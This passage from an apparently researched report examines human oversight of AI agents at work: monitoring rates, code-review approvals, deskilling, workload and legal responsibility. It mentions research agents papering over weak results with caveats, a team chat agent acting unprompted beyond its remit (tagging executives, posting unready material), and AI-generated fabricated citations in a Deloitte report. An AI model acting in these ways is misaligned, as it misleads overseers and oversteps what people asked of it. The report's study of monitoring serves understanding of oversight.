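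AI reviewers had already found many of these problems. Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended accepting a paper in dozens of rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats to weak results when they should have redesigned the study. Detecting a fault therefore may not improve the work if the agent receiving the criticism has poor judgement about what to do next. In a company, a person may still have to decide that an agent should start again.

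Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. They may also have favoured their own approach to the question. Conference reviewing is also erratic, and when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But these papers were not borderline, and both graders were confident. A second run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software, had similar problems. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

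The results are compatible with Anthropic's index. A task that Claude "leads" may be one that an engineer has already defined well, whereas Kirgis and colleagues asked for a whole research project. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar difference. On a test of reproducing published results from existing code and data, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale 15 months later. Unlike deciding which experiment would settle a question, reproducing a result has a right answer that a program can check.

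The experiment also suggests how much time thorough supervision takes. Careful grading took days, even though the graders had already spent months on the same questions. If a research group received one such paper from an agent every week, an expert would have to spend much of their time reading them.

### How often people approve or stop agents

Businesses often give AI a whole task instead of working through it step by step. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) reports that 77% of companies' use of Claude through its programming interface involved automation, often with the whole task delegated. Individuals also spend long periods directing agents. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic says users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

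In the code-review records of the company that He and colleagues studied, about half of all pull requests received human approval without a comment, both before and after AI began writing most of them. Asking for human approval therefore does not ensure that the reviewer contributes anything to the work.

Anthropic's figures show that its monitoring rarely stops an agent while it is working. About 30,000 agents were active on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Raj reports that an automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that month, so the monitor must have blocked over 21,000. A second system reviews the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person.

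That is one flagged transcript in 2,000. For each case that a person sees, the agents make about 4.5 million decisions. Anthropic's engineers also review work in the ordinary way. But at this scale a person cannot follow what the agents do, so oversight depends almost entirely on whether the software picks the right 50 cases.

A low rate of blocking could mean that agents seldom attempt anything harmful, or that the monitor misses much of the harm they attempt. To tell which, Anthropic would need people to examine a random sample of the actions that the monitor allowed.

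### What logs leave out

None of the records in this section show how carefully a reviewer checked a change before approving it. A reviewer who reads the change for 20 minutes and finds nothing wrong can leave the same approval record as one who never opens the file. Timestamps can reveal an approval made two seconds after the request, but an hour's delay doesn't show that the reviewer spent the hour reading. Comments are only slightly better evidence, since a remark about a variable's name doesn't show that the reviewer understood the change.

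Logs also record only the errors that someone notices. A company reverts a faulty change after it causes visible trouble, so a security weakness that nobody has exploited does not appear in the logs. The steady revert rate that He and colleagues found could mean that the AI reviewers replaced human ones successfully, that human reviewers had never caught many serious bugs, or that nobody had noticed the new errors by April 2026. He and colleagues say that their measures cover a short period and miss defects that do not lead to a revert and code that will be hard to maintain.

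The records show how often reviewers rejected or changed the AI's work, but not how often that work was wrong, so nobody can use them to calculate the values in the override formula.

A company could fill part of this gap by mixing 200 changes that were approved without comment with others that received detailed comments, then asking experienced engineers to review them all again without knowing which were which. If the engineers found many more faults in the changes approved without comment, those approvals would have been too quick. At 30 minutes per change, reviewing those 200 alone would take 100 hours, and the check would work only if the company still had engineers able to find the faults.

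## Studies of whether supervisors keep the skill to check

A company can run out of people who can find an agent's faults if experienced staff lose the skill, new staff never acquire it, or the company stops hiring the juniors who would have become supervisors. People call all of these "deskilling", but they require different responses. Regular practice might help a rusty clerk, but it doesn't help a company that has no junior clerks to promote.

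### Experts who lose a skill

Bainbridge predicted that people who only watch an automatic system would lose the skill to take over from it. The best-known evidence that AI has this effect comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and their detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

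Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The clinics switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

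The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

Over the same months, the number of examinations almost doubled, because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022 and the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The two clinics with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance. The result also depends heavily on the five women doctors, whose detection rate fell by 15.1 points. The rate among the 14 men fell by 2.9 points, which could easily be due to chance.

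In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the original 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already got worse. But detection would have fallen both with and without AI if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

Even if the doctors did get worse, they may not have lost any skill. They had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and three months is a short time to lose the ability to recognise an adenoma. The researchers suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused when the AI was off.

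A Norwegian trial fits this explanation. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and in 27.2% after losing it. Three of them got better and three got worse.

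The Norwegian trial is the nearest thing to a replication of the Polish study, but its doctors had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Any harm may therefore have worn off. The Norwegian doctors may also have relied on the AI less, since it did not raise the experienced doctors' detection rate while they had it. The trial cannot rule out a modest loss, because its confidence interval includes a fall of about five points. *Augmentation or erosion*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study.

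### Learners who never acquire it

Evidence about learning is stronger because researchers can randomly assign people to work with or without AI. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) did this at Anthropic with 52 programmers. More than half had at least seven years' coding experience, but none had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two coding exercises using it. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

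The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, according to Anthropic's summary. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which a supervisor of an AI programmer has to do. Those who worked without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves. The programmers with AI were not significantly faster, but they all finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without AI ran out of time.

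Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and found six ways of using the assistant.

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
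| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

People who tried to understand the code scored about as well as those who had no AI, even if the AI had written it. But the groups were tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure what people would remember a month later. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with AI agents, since people using them spend less time working out what to ask.

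*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) supports the same conclusion over a longer period, though it is not an experiment. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records suggested that they were letting AI replace practice tended to improve more slowly. This was not true of those who had reached elite student competitions, and the paper suggests that such competitions select people who use AI to add to their practice.

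The type of help may matter too. A coding assistant can do the whole task, whereas a colonoscopy system, much like a teacher, points to a spot on the screen that the trainee then has to examine. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the records of six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI did better in their later examinations. The Norwegian trial was less encouraging. Its seven inexperienced doctors found growths in 31.9% of examinations before AI and 39.5% with it, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they were no better once the AI was gone than at the start.

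Employers could easily miss this kind of loss. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that data on AI adoption show much more about how people use their existing skills than about whether they are gaining new ones. Until something breaks, a trainee who pastes in working code leaves the same record as one who understands the code.

### Companies that hire fewer beginners

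Most supervisors start as juniors, so a company that hires fewer juniors may have fewer capable supervisors later. Suppose that clerks in an accounts department typically become supervisors after six years. If the company stopped hiring clerks today, it would not run short of candidates for promotion for six years, and any clerks it hired then would typically need another six years to become supervisors.

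The most detailed data on junior jobs come from ADP, an American payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's monthly records of between 3.5 and 5 million employees to compare occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks AI can do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of these workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the others. This shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

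Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing the ones they had, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. The researchers suggest that AI may be taking over the routine, checkable work that used to justify hiring beginners, while experienced workers have practical knowledge it cannot easily replace.

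Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the decline, and other economists have proposed other explanations. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. Lambert and Schindler, in *The Broken Ladder* (2026), point to remote work, which may make companies less willing to hire beginners. In their data, the link between AI exposure and junior hiring becomes much weaker once they account for remote work.

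Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested both explanations. Without adjustment, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The figure was 17.8 after adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates and 15.2 after adjusting for Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work. Exposed jobs also did worse among occupations that people cannot do from home, such as bookkeeping clerk. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payroll records, which may explain the disagreement.

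Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Adjusting for the share of workers with a degree halves the estimate to 9.1 points, which is only weakly significant. In occupations where more than 70% of workers are graduates, young people's employment fell overall and AI exposure made little difference. The fall may therefore reflect problems in the graduate job market, perhaps because the pandemic disrupted graduates' education. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge universities teach, so adjusting for education could also remove part of AI's effect.

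The payroll sample is also not typical of the whole economy. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in a large national survey, too small to distinguish from zero. But the two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, which probably include many employers of AI agents.

None of these figures measures how well people can check AI's work. A company with fewer juniors could still train enough supervisors by teaching each junior more, but it would have to do so deliberately, because juniors would no longer learn by doing the routine work.

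### Testing the remedies

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now." The studies above give some indirect evidence on four possible remedies, but none randomly assigned people to a remedy and later measured their skill.

Periods of work without AI come closest to having been tested. The Polish doctors did almost half of their later examinations without AI, and their detection rate on those examinations still fell. If AI caused the fall, alternating between days with and without AI was not enough to prevent it. The Norwegian doctors did at least as well as could be expected after a longer period without AI, but nobody measured whether their unaided performance had dropped in the meantime, so the trial cannot show that the break restored any skill. Budzyń and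 colleagues call for trials in which doctors switch between working with and without AI in a random order.

A company would also have to make sure that people worked without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. In the second, where the warning was stricter, about 25% did. The researchers solved the problem by moving to another recruitment platform and recording participants' screens, but employees might resent being recorded.

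Simulated failures would give supervisors practice at the events that matter most, as flight simulators do for pilots. A supervisor who reviews 100 invoices a day from an agent that is right 99% of the time sees about one error a day. If the company planted three more, the supervisor would get four times as much practice and could learn immediately which planted errors they had missed. Over a month, the company would plant 60 errors, enough to notice if the share that a supervisor caught fell from three quarters to a half. The planted errors would have to resemble the agent's real ones, and the company would need a reliable way to remove them before any money left the bank.

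People keep practising if they attempt the task before seeing the AI's answer, which can also reduce over-reliance. The programmers who asked only about concepts did something similar and learned well, but they had chosen to work that way. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, found that people asked for AI help more often when asking had a smaller downside, and that those who asked did worse once the help was gone. A company could therefore delay the agent's answer slightly, for example until the supervisor has entered their own. This would take more of the supervisor's time, so it may be practical only for a sample of the work.

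Companies could rotate reviewers in two ways. Moving supervisors from one agent to another might keep them alert, but it gives them no practice at the task and less time to learn each agent's weaknesses. Moving people between doing the work and reviewing it would maintain both skills, if the company still has enough work for people to do. The second way is more promising, but the only evidence for it is the general finding that people learn from solving problems themselves.

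### Doing the task and checking it

Keeping up the skill of doing a task takes a lot of time and effort, and a supervisor may not always need it. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing out of their quiz because they expected that, as AI wrote more code, remembering exact commands would matter less, while understanding concepts, reading code and finding errors would matter more. The two programmers who let the AI write everything and then asked it questions scored 86%, which hints that people can learn to check work they have not done. But the group that wrote its own code was better at finding errors than the group with AI, so doing the task may still be one of the best ways to learn to check it.

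A supervisor probably needs more skill to notice what an AI has missed than to check what it has flagged. A doctor who sees a box around a spot on the screen only has to judge whether the spot is a growth, but to find a growth the AI has missed, the doctor has to search the bowel as if there were no AI. Similarly, a clerk who has never processed invoices by hand can look into a price difference that Heath Ledger has reported. To notice a suspicious supplier that the agent has passed without comment, the clerk has to know what normal invoices look like.

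A company could therefore train some reviewers only to check the problems the agent reports, and reserve practice at the full task for reviewers who look for problems it missed. It would also need some people who can do the whole job when the agent is out of service.

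## Surveys and interviews on workload, targets and AI bosses

An AI agent can change how colleagues treat one another, and code-review logs and skill tests do not record this change. For *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people from 11 teams that had an AI agent in their group chat. The researchers all work for Google, but they describe the company they studied only as a large technology company.

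### An agent in the team chat

Team Agent had its own account, so a team could give it the same access to chats, documents and code as a human colleague. It summarised discussions, answered questions, scheduled meetings and filed software bug reports. Without being asked, it also commented on documents, joined conversations and sent people private messages, sometimes about their tone. More than 20 teams used it, and it gave over 11,000 responses in five months.

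Opinions of the agent varied widely. One person called it a "lifesaver". It found a design document that had sat unnoticed in a chat for a month, and a technical lead then approved the design. But it treated old notes as current. One team arrived in the morning to find its documents full of comments about supposed errors, and developers had to leave their normal work to deal with them. The agent also tagged a vice president in 16 bugs and posted a link to a poster its author was not ready to show anyone.

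People also began to treat each other differently. When someone asked for help in the chat, the agent often replied first, and colleagues assumed the problem was being handled even if the reply was useless. One person felt they always had to be positive in case the agent complained about their tone. Others moved sensitive discussions, such as those about hiring, to private chats without the agent, and one suspected that their team was using the shared chat less. A manager who relies on that chat to learn about problems would then hear about fewer of them.

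Several people said an agent should earn its freedom to act by starting with easy tasks, as a junior employee does. Some teams tried this, but the agent's success at one task did little to help them predict how it would do at the next. The agent could find an obscure bug that no human would have looked for, then misread a friendly debate as a quarrel and propose a meeting to resolve it. Staff were more patient with such mistakes when they saw the agent as their own experiment. One person who felt it had been "thrust upon us" resented almost everything it did unprompted.

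These interviews show a range of reactions but not how common each one is, because the researchers deliberately recruited both supporters and critics. Eight of the 17 interviewees had used the agent for a month or less. Some of the paper's authors had built the agent, but the interviewers had no part in its design and showed the developers only findings and anonymised quotations.

### What Microsoft staff want from colleagues

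Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and drew up a list of 75 qualities of a good colleague. In July and August 2026, they then surveyed 1,534 other employees, most of whom used AI several times a day. About half rated how important the qualities were in a person, and the rest rated the same qualities in an AI system.

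Ratings differed clearly for 37 of the qualities. Respondents wanted AI to have expert knowledge, show its sources and admit uncertainty. They wanted people to take ownership of the result and responsibility for mistakes. They disagreed most about whether AI should be warm. Some liked support from a system that would not judge them, while others thought artificial care was insincere or might replace care from people.

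AI let the interviewees get further without help, but this could isolate them from colleagues. One described "drifting off onto your own little island", and another made a point of stopping to ask a colleague whether the work still made sense. People could also ask AI to explain what they had not understood about a colleague's specialism. This saved time but removed some of the conversations that had helped them get to know each other.

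Only 10.7% of the 20,000 invited employees returned the survey, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply. Microsoft sells AI products, so its staff may be more used to them than people in a typical accounts department. The ratings show what employees say they value, which may differ from how they treat a colleague who has those qualities.

### How AI raises expectations

The most direct way to raise expectations is to set a target, as the software company in the code-review study did when it asked engineers to double their output within a year. An employer can also reward the use of AI. According to beSpacific's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026), an extract from a *Harvard Business Review* article, Meta counts lines of AI-generated code among its performance measures for engineers. Other firms reward staff for the number of tokens (the small pieces of text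 that AI models process and users are charged for) they use. Both measures reward volume, so they have the drawbacks already described for targets based on lines of code.

Some employers compare staff with AI agents. One executive told The Irish Times that his company's agents were good at forecasting demand for thousands of products and monitoring stock. The people who had always done these tasks still had their jobs, but managers were discussing whether those roles would last. Such a comparison should include the time people spend checking the agents' work. Suppose a clerk takes 12 minutes to process an invoice and an agent takes one. If someone then spends five minutes checking the agent's work, the invoice takes six minutes in all, so the process is twice as fast rather than 12 times as fast.

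Expectations can rise without any instruction from managers. For *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, Ranganathan and Ye (2026) spent eight months studying an American technology company with about 200 employees and conducted more than 40 interviews. The company offered AI tools but did not require anyone to use them. Staff worked faster but soon filled the time they saved with new work. They took on tasks that used to belong to other people and worked during breaks and evenings. For example, product managers and designers began to write code, which engineers then had to spend time correcting.

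The study followed staff closely, but it covered one company and had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the extra work they would have taken on anyway. Its findings fit the experience of Jack Downey, a consultant who builds automated systems with AI. He told CBS News, in *Is AI productivity prompting burnout?*, that he finds it hard to stop because another improvement is always possible. He now sets deadlines for himself and the AI.

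Saved time doesn't necessarily go to more interesting work either. Slack's *Despite AI enthusiasm, Workforce Index reveals workers aren't yet unlocking its benefits*, a 2024 survey of more than 10,000 desk workers, found that people were likely to spend saved time on routine administration instead of learning. In the same survey, 81% of AI users said the tools had made them more productive. Slack sells workplace software, so it has an interest in the productivity finding, but less obviously in the one about routine administration.

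### "AI brain fry"

The *Harvard Business Review* article that describes Meta's targets also popularised the term "AI brain fry", which it defines as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's cognitive capacity. Its authors, mostly from the consultancy BCG, surveyed 1,488 full-time American workers at large companies, according to BCG's summary of the study. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI said yes when asked if they had ever experienced it. Because the question covered any past experience, a single afternoon of fatigue would count as much as months of exhaustion.

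Search Engine Journal's *Marketers Report Highest Rates Of AI 'Brain Fry,' Report Finds* puts the rate of AI "brain fry" at about a quarter for marketing staff and 5% for legal and compliance staff. These figures are less certain than the overall rate because each comes from only part of the sample.

The survey also asked how closely people had to oversee their AI tools. Fortune (2026) gives reading and interpreting a language model's text as an example of close oversight, and having an agent complete administrative tasks as an example of light oversight. People whose tools needed close oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more fatigue and 19% more information overload. A supervisor with one agent whose reports need careful reading could therefore be more tired than one with several agents that do routine filing.

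People with brain fry scored 11% higher on a measure of minor mistakes and 39% higher on one of major mistakes. They were also more likely to intend to leave their jobs (34% against 25%). Respondents reported all of this themselves, and nobody checked their work for errors. A person who is exhausted for some other reason may give gloomier answers to every question, including how much oversight the AI needs. Employers may also give the most AI tools to people who already have the heaviest workloads. The survey linked oversight, fatigue and mistakes, but it cannot show that oversight caused the other two.

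The study also found that people who used AI to replace routine tasks had burnout scores 15% lower, although they were no less mentally tired. The researchers treat burnout as mainly emotional exhaustion, and brain fry as a strain on attention and memory. A clerk who no longer types in invoices might therefore enjoy the job more but still get a headache from checking an agent's decisions.

A larger BCG survey, of 11,749 white-collar employees in 14 countries, found the same mixture. *AI reshapes jobs while increasing mental demands* (Malinga, 2026) reports that AI improved employees' experience of work but made it more mentally demanding, and that 67% of regular users said they were more satisfied with their jobs. BCG, which advises companies on adopting AI, calls this a "joy paradox". An employer could not judge from high satisfaction scores alone whether its supervisors were still alert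 enough to find mistakes.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Estimates of how many AI agents one person should run at once range from two to ten. Brian Elliott, a former Google and Slack executive who advises companies on the future of work, told The Irish Times that he had heard people say engineers should run ten, but that he has learned to run no more than two or three. Entrepreneur's *Workers Are Managing AI Bots* describes Daytona, an AI start-up whose 16 engineers oversee about five agents each and no longer write code themselves.

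Differences in the work may explain part of the disagreement. The maximum number of agents a person can supervise is the time an agent takes per task divided by the time the supervisor spends on that task. If an agent finishes a task every hour and the supervisor spends 12 minutes briefing it and checking the result, five agents fill the supervisor's day. Faster agents lower this limit. If a new version finishes in half an hour and each task still needs 12 minutes of supervision, the same person can manage only two and a half agents. The practical limit is lower because switching between tasks takes time and agents do not finish at evenly spaced times.

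*AI Brain Fry*, in Elliott's newsletter The Work Forward, says that four hours spent managing a person yields about 40 hours of work, while four hours spent managing an agent that never stops yields 168. That gives the manager about six minutes for each hour of the person's work and less than a minute and a half for each hour of the agent's.

The newsletter warns that engineers who use five or ten agents are probably producing worse work, citing the brain-fry survey. People in that survey felt more productive with two AI tools than with one, and slightly more productive still with three, but less productive with four or more. The survey counted tools, so it does not establish a limit of three agents. A programmer can run ten agents inside a single tool, while someone who uses four chatbots may run no agents at all. The productivity results also reflect how people felt rather than measured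 output. A company could find the limit for a particular job by randomly allowing engineers three, five or ten agents for a month, then having independent reviewers count the faults in the finished work.

### Pay for supervising agents

Companies often pay managers more when they manage more people, so it is unclear what to pay someone who manages AI agents. Kit Krugman, chief people officer at the supply-chain software company Altana, told The Irish Times that if everyone manages agents, one could argue that everyone has management duties and should be paid for them. Many employees have taken on this work without a raise or a new title, according to Entrepreneur.

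Managing AI agents can be more demanding than managing people, according to Sinda Khenine, an engineer at Electrolux who does both. She told Business Insider, as relayed by Entrepreneur, that agents need extensive setup and continual attention once they start. Her account challenges one argument against extra pay, which is that agents are easier to manage because they need feedback and direction but don't have careers to plan or feelings to hurt. Khenine also spends less time on the engineering she originally loved, so extra pay might have to compensate for less enjoyable work as well as more responsibility.

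The human resources specialists who spoke to The Irish Times agreed that a manager who replaced half of their staff with several dozen agents would not have their pay cut. That protects people who already earn a manager's salary, but not a clerk who has started doing a manager's work.

An employer could base supervisors' pay on how difficult the checking is and how much harm a missed error could do. A supervisor of one agent that releases large payments might then earn more than a supervisor of ten agents that sort email. Paying by the number of agents would work poorly because it would encourage people to run more agents than they can check.

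### Credit for joint work

Microsoft employees disagreed about acknowledging AI's part in a piece of work. Choudhuri and colleagues asked them what they considered good and bad practice when a coworker used AI on work they received. In 11.9% of the 991 usable answers, employees said the coworker should disclose that AI was involved and how much it had done. One person suggested listing AI as a co-author, and another compared disclosure to admitting that an answer came from Google. But in 5.0% of answers, employees saw no need for special disclosure or thought the real lapse was failing to use AI. One called it "irresponsible" not to use AI if it was available.

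Choudhuri and colleagues cite research in which people trusted coworkers less, and thought them less competent, after learning that they had used AI. If a company asks staff to disclose AI use and its managers then mark down those who comply, staff will learn to keep quiet.

Crediting the AI would not settle who is responsible. Respondents rated ownership and related qualities in AI, and in 59% of their explanations they said that people had to remain accountable. A company could therefore record what the AI did, so that readers know what to check, and name one person who answers for the result. It should also credit reviewers. One respondent said that AI had made plausible-looking work easy to produce, and relied most on colleagues who caught wrong assumptions before release.

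### Who pays for poor AI output

A report that takes one employee two minutes to generate may take a colleague an hour to check. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a survey in which 38% of American desk workers had received "workslop", meaning careless AI-generated work. Those workers estimated that they spent 3.4 hours a month dealing with it. At those rates, a department of 100 people would lose about 130 hours a month, even though the employees who generated the work might appear more productive.

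Most of the Microsoft respondents thought that the sender should bear this cost. Their answers could fall under several headings.

| What respondents expected of the sender | Share of 991 answers |
|---|---|
| Read and check the work before sending it | 63.6% |
| Understand it well enough to explain and answer for it | 21.8% |
| Do not leave the recipient to do the checking or editing | 18.9% |
| Challenge the AI instead of treating its answer as final | 16.6% |
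| Match the checking to the stakes, with a person responsible | 8.8% |
| Say which parts were checked and what is unresolved | 4.8% |

The question was open-ended, so the shares count only people who thought to mention a duty, and others may also have agreed with it. A few people objected to notes asking the recipient to verify AI-generated text, because such notes pass on work the sender skipped. Others complained that colleagues who were supposed to review their code only ran it through an AI reviewer, which they could have done themselves.

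Some respondents put the responsibility on employers that require or reward AI use. One said that everyone put their work into AI because the company told them to. If a company sets targets for AI use but allows no time for checking, telling staff to be more conscientious is unlikely to help. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that teams agree in advance who checks what and how thoroughly, and include a short note with each piece of work on what the AI did and what remains uncertain.

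None of this covers an agent that sends work on its own initiative. When Team Agent filled documents with mistaken comments, the developers who opened them had to deal with the comments themselves, because there was no careless colleague to send them back to. A company that allows this would need to make someone responsible for cleaning up after the agent and give them an easy way to undo everything it did.

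### Software that manages people

Warehouse and delivery workers have taken instructions from software for years. In *Algorithms at Work* (2020), a review of research on algorithmic management, Kellogg, Valentine and Christin describe how such software can recommend or restrict what workers do next, record and rate their work, and reward them or help replace them. The law limits automated dismissal in some places.

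The clearest warning about injuries concerns Amazon. *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"*, published in 2024 by the majority staff of the US Senate's labour committee, found that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. It also described an internal Amazon study that linked the speed of work to injuries. Amazon rejected the report and said a second internal team had found the study's analysis invalid. The report comes from politicians who were critical of the company, and comparing injury rates cannot separate the effects of software from those of the physical work or differences in how carefully companies record injuries.

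Turnover is even harder to attribute. Kantor, Weise and Ashford (2021) reported in the *New York Times* article *The Amazon That Customers Don't See* that Amazon was losing hourly workers at a rate of about 150% a year even before the pandemic. Workers may have left because of the pace the software enforced, the pay, the hours or better jobs elsewhere.

Delivery apps that use similar software can leave workers with different amounts of freedom. *Algorithmic Control in Platform Food Delivery Work* (Griesbach, Reich and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 955 delivery workers and interviewed 55. All of the platforms used algorithms to assign and evaluate work, but Instacart controlled workers' time and activities more strictly than the others. How much autonomy workers lost therefore depended partly on the company's choices.

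*A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) combined 94 samples of workers. It found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance, but it did find that monitoring increased stress. Workers had better attitudes when employers monitored them openly and less intrusively.

The office workers who used Team Agent had similar objections, even though it had no formal authority over them. Some compared it to "big brother" or disliked being "babysat". One thought only a manager should give feedback on behaviour. Others wanted the agent to chase colleagues about unfinished tasks or to tell them when they were wrong. A manager said it might be useful if the agent criticised them when no human dared to. Staff may therefore accept reminders about the work more readily than comments about themselves.

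### Would people work for an AI boss?

Most Americans would not want an AI boss. In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 American adults, conducted between 19 and 23 March 2026, 15% said they would be willing to have a job in which their direct supervisor was an AI program that assigned tasks and set schedules, according to ARY News' *AI Manager Role Accepted by 15 Percent of Americans in New Poll* (2026). About four in five preferred a human, according to TechRadar's *More and more workers say they'd be happy with an AI boss*. The poll does not support TechRadar's headline, because a single poll cannot show an increase and the sample consisted of adults in general, not only workers.

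The question was also hypothetical, and respondents may have pictured different things. A delivery driver whose app chooses every job already has something close to an AI boss, but may not think of the app that way. An office worker may imagine a chatbot that refuses them a day off. The answers would have been more informative if the poll had said whether the AI could dismiss workers and whether they could appeal to a human.

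A British poll seems more favourable. Cawley (2026), in *A third of workers believe having an AI boss would make them more productive*, reports on a survey of 600 UK staff for Careerminds, a company that helps people who have lost their jobs find new ones. The two polls do not contradict each other, since people could expect an AI boss to make them more productive and still not want one, perhaps because it would push them harder. Careerminds' figure deserves less weight than Quinnipiac's, because a company that commissions a poll can choose questions likely to attract publicity and need not publish dull results. The figure is also a prediction by people most of whom have never had an AI boss.

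TechRadar reports that 76% of the Americans Quinnipiac surveyed wanted more transparency from companies about their use of AI, and 74% wanted more government regulation. Among those with jobs, 30% were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. These answers suggest unease, but they do not measure whether people trust their own employer, whom they may know much better than companies in general.

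An employer could find that out by asking its staff about specific practices, such as who can read what an agent records, whether those records affect their performance reviews and whether their team could refuse to use the agent. Staff would have more reason to answer frankly if an outside organisation collected the answers and the employer saw only the totals.

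## Failed supervision and legal responsibility

When an AI system makes a mistake that a person was supposed to catch, it may be unclear who should answer for it to those affected, such as a client who receives a flawed report or an employee who loses a job because of a flawed score. The cases below involve a consultancy's report, an AI agent that entered a government website, a model that OpenAI paused internally, and a self-driving car. In each case, the main questions are what authority the AI had, what its supervisors could see, when someone noticed the failure, who answered for it and what changed.

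### Deloitte's report on welfare penalties

In December 2024 the Australian government commissioned the professional services firm Deloitte to check whether the computer system behind its automated welfare penalties was working as intended. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited academic works that do not exist and contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment. Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors* gives the price as A$440,000.

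Letters and emails from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which commissioned the report, show that the department had agreed that Deloitte could use specific AI tools to analyse computer code, and that Deloitte also used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case. Deloitte later accepted that its use of generative AI had probably contributed to the errors. It acknowledged that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about its use of AI.

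Most of these errors were easy to see. A reviewer could have looked up each book in a library catalogue and compared the quotation with the judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, told reporters that he knew at once something was wrong when he saw an unfamiliar book attributed to a colleague. Other errors were harder to find. A journalist told the department in a query that the report had used a real article to support a point about software design, although the article argued against excessive conditions on benefits. A reviewer would have had to read the article to find that mistake.

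Deloitte's reviewers could have checked the references as well as anyone, so their failure did not result from the AI outperforming them. The department, which published the report, could have checked the references too. Seven weeks passed between the date of the report and the journalist's query on 22 August.

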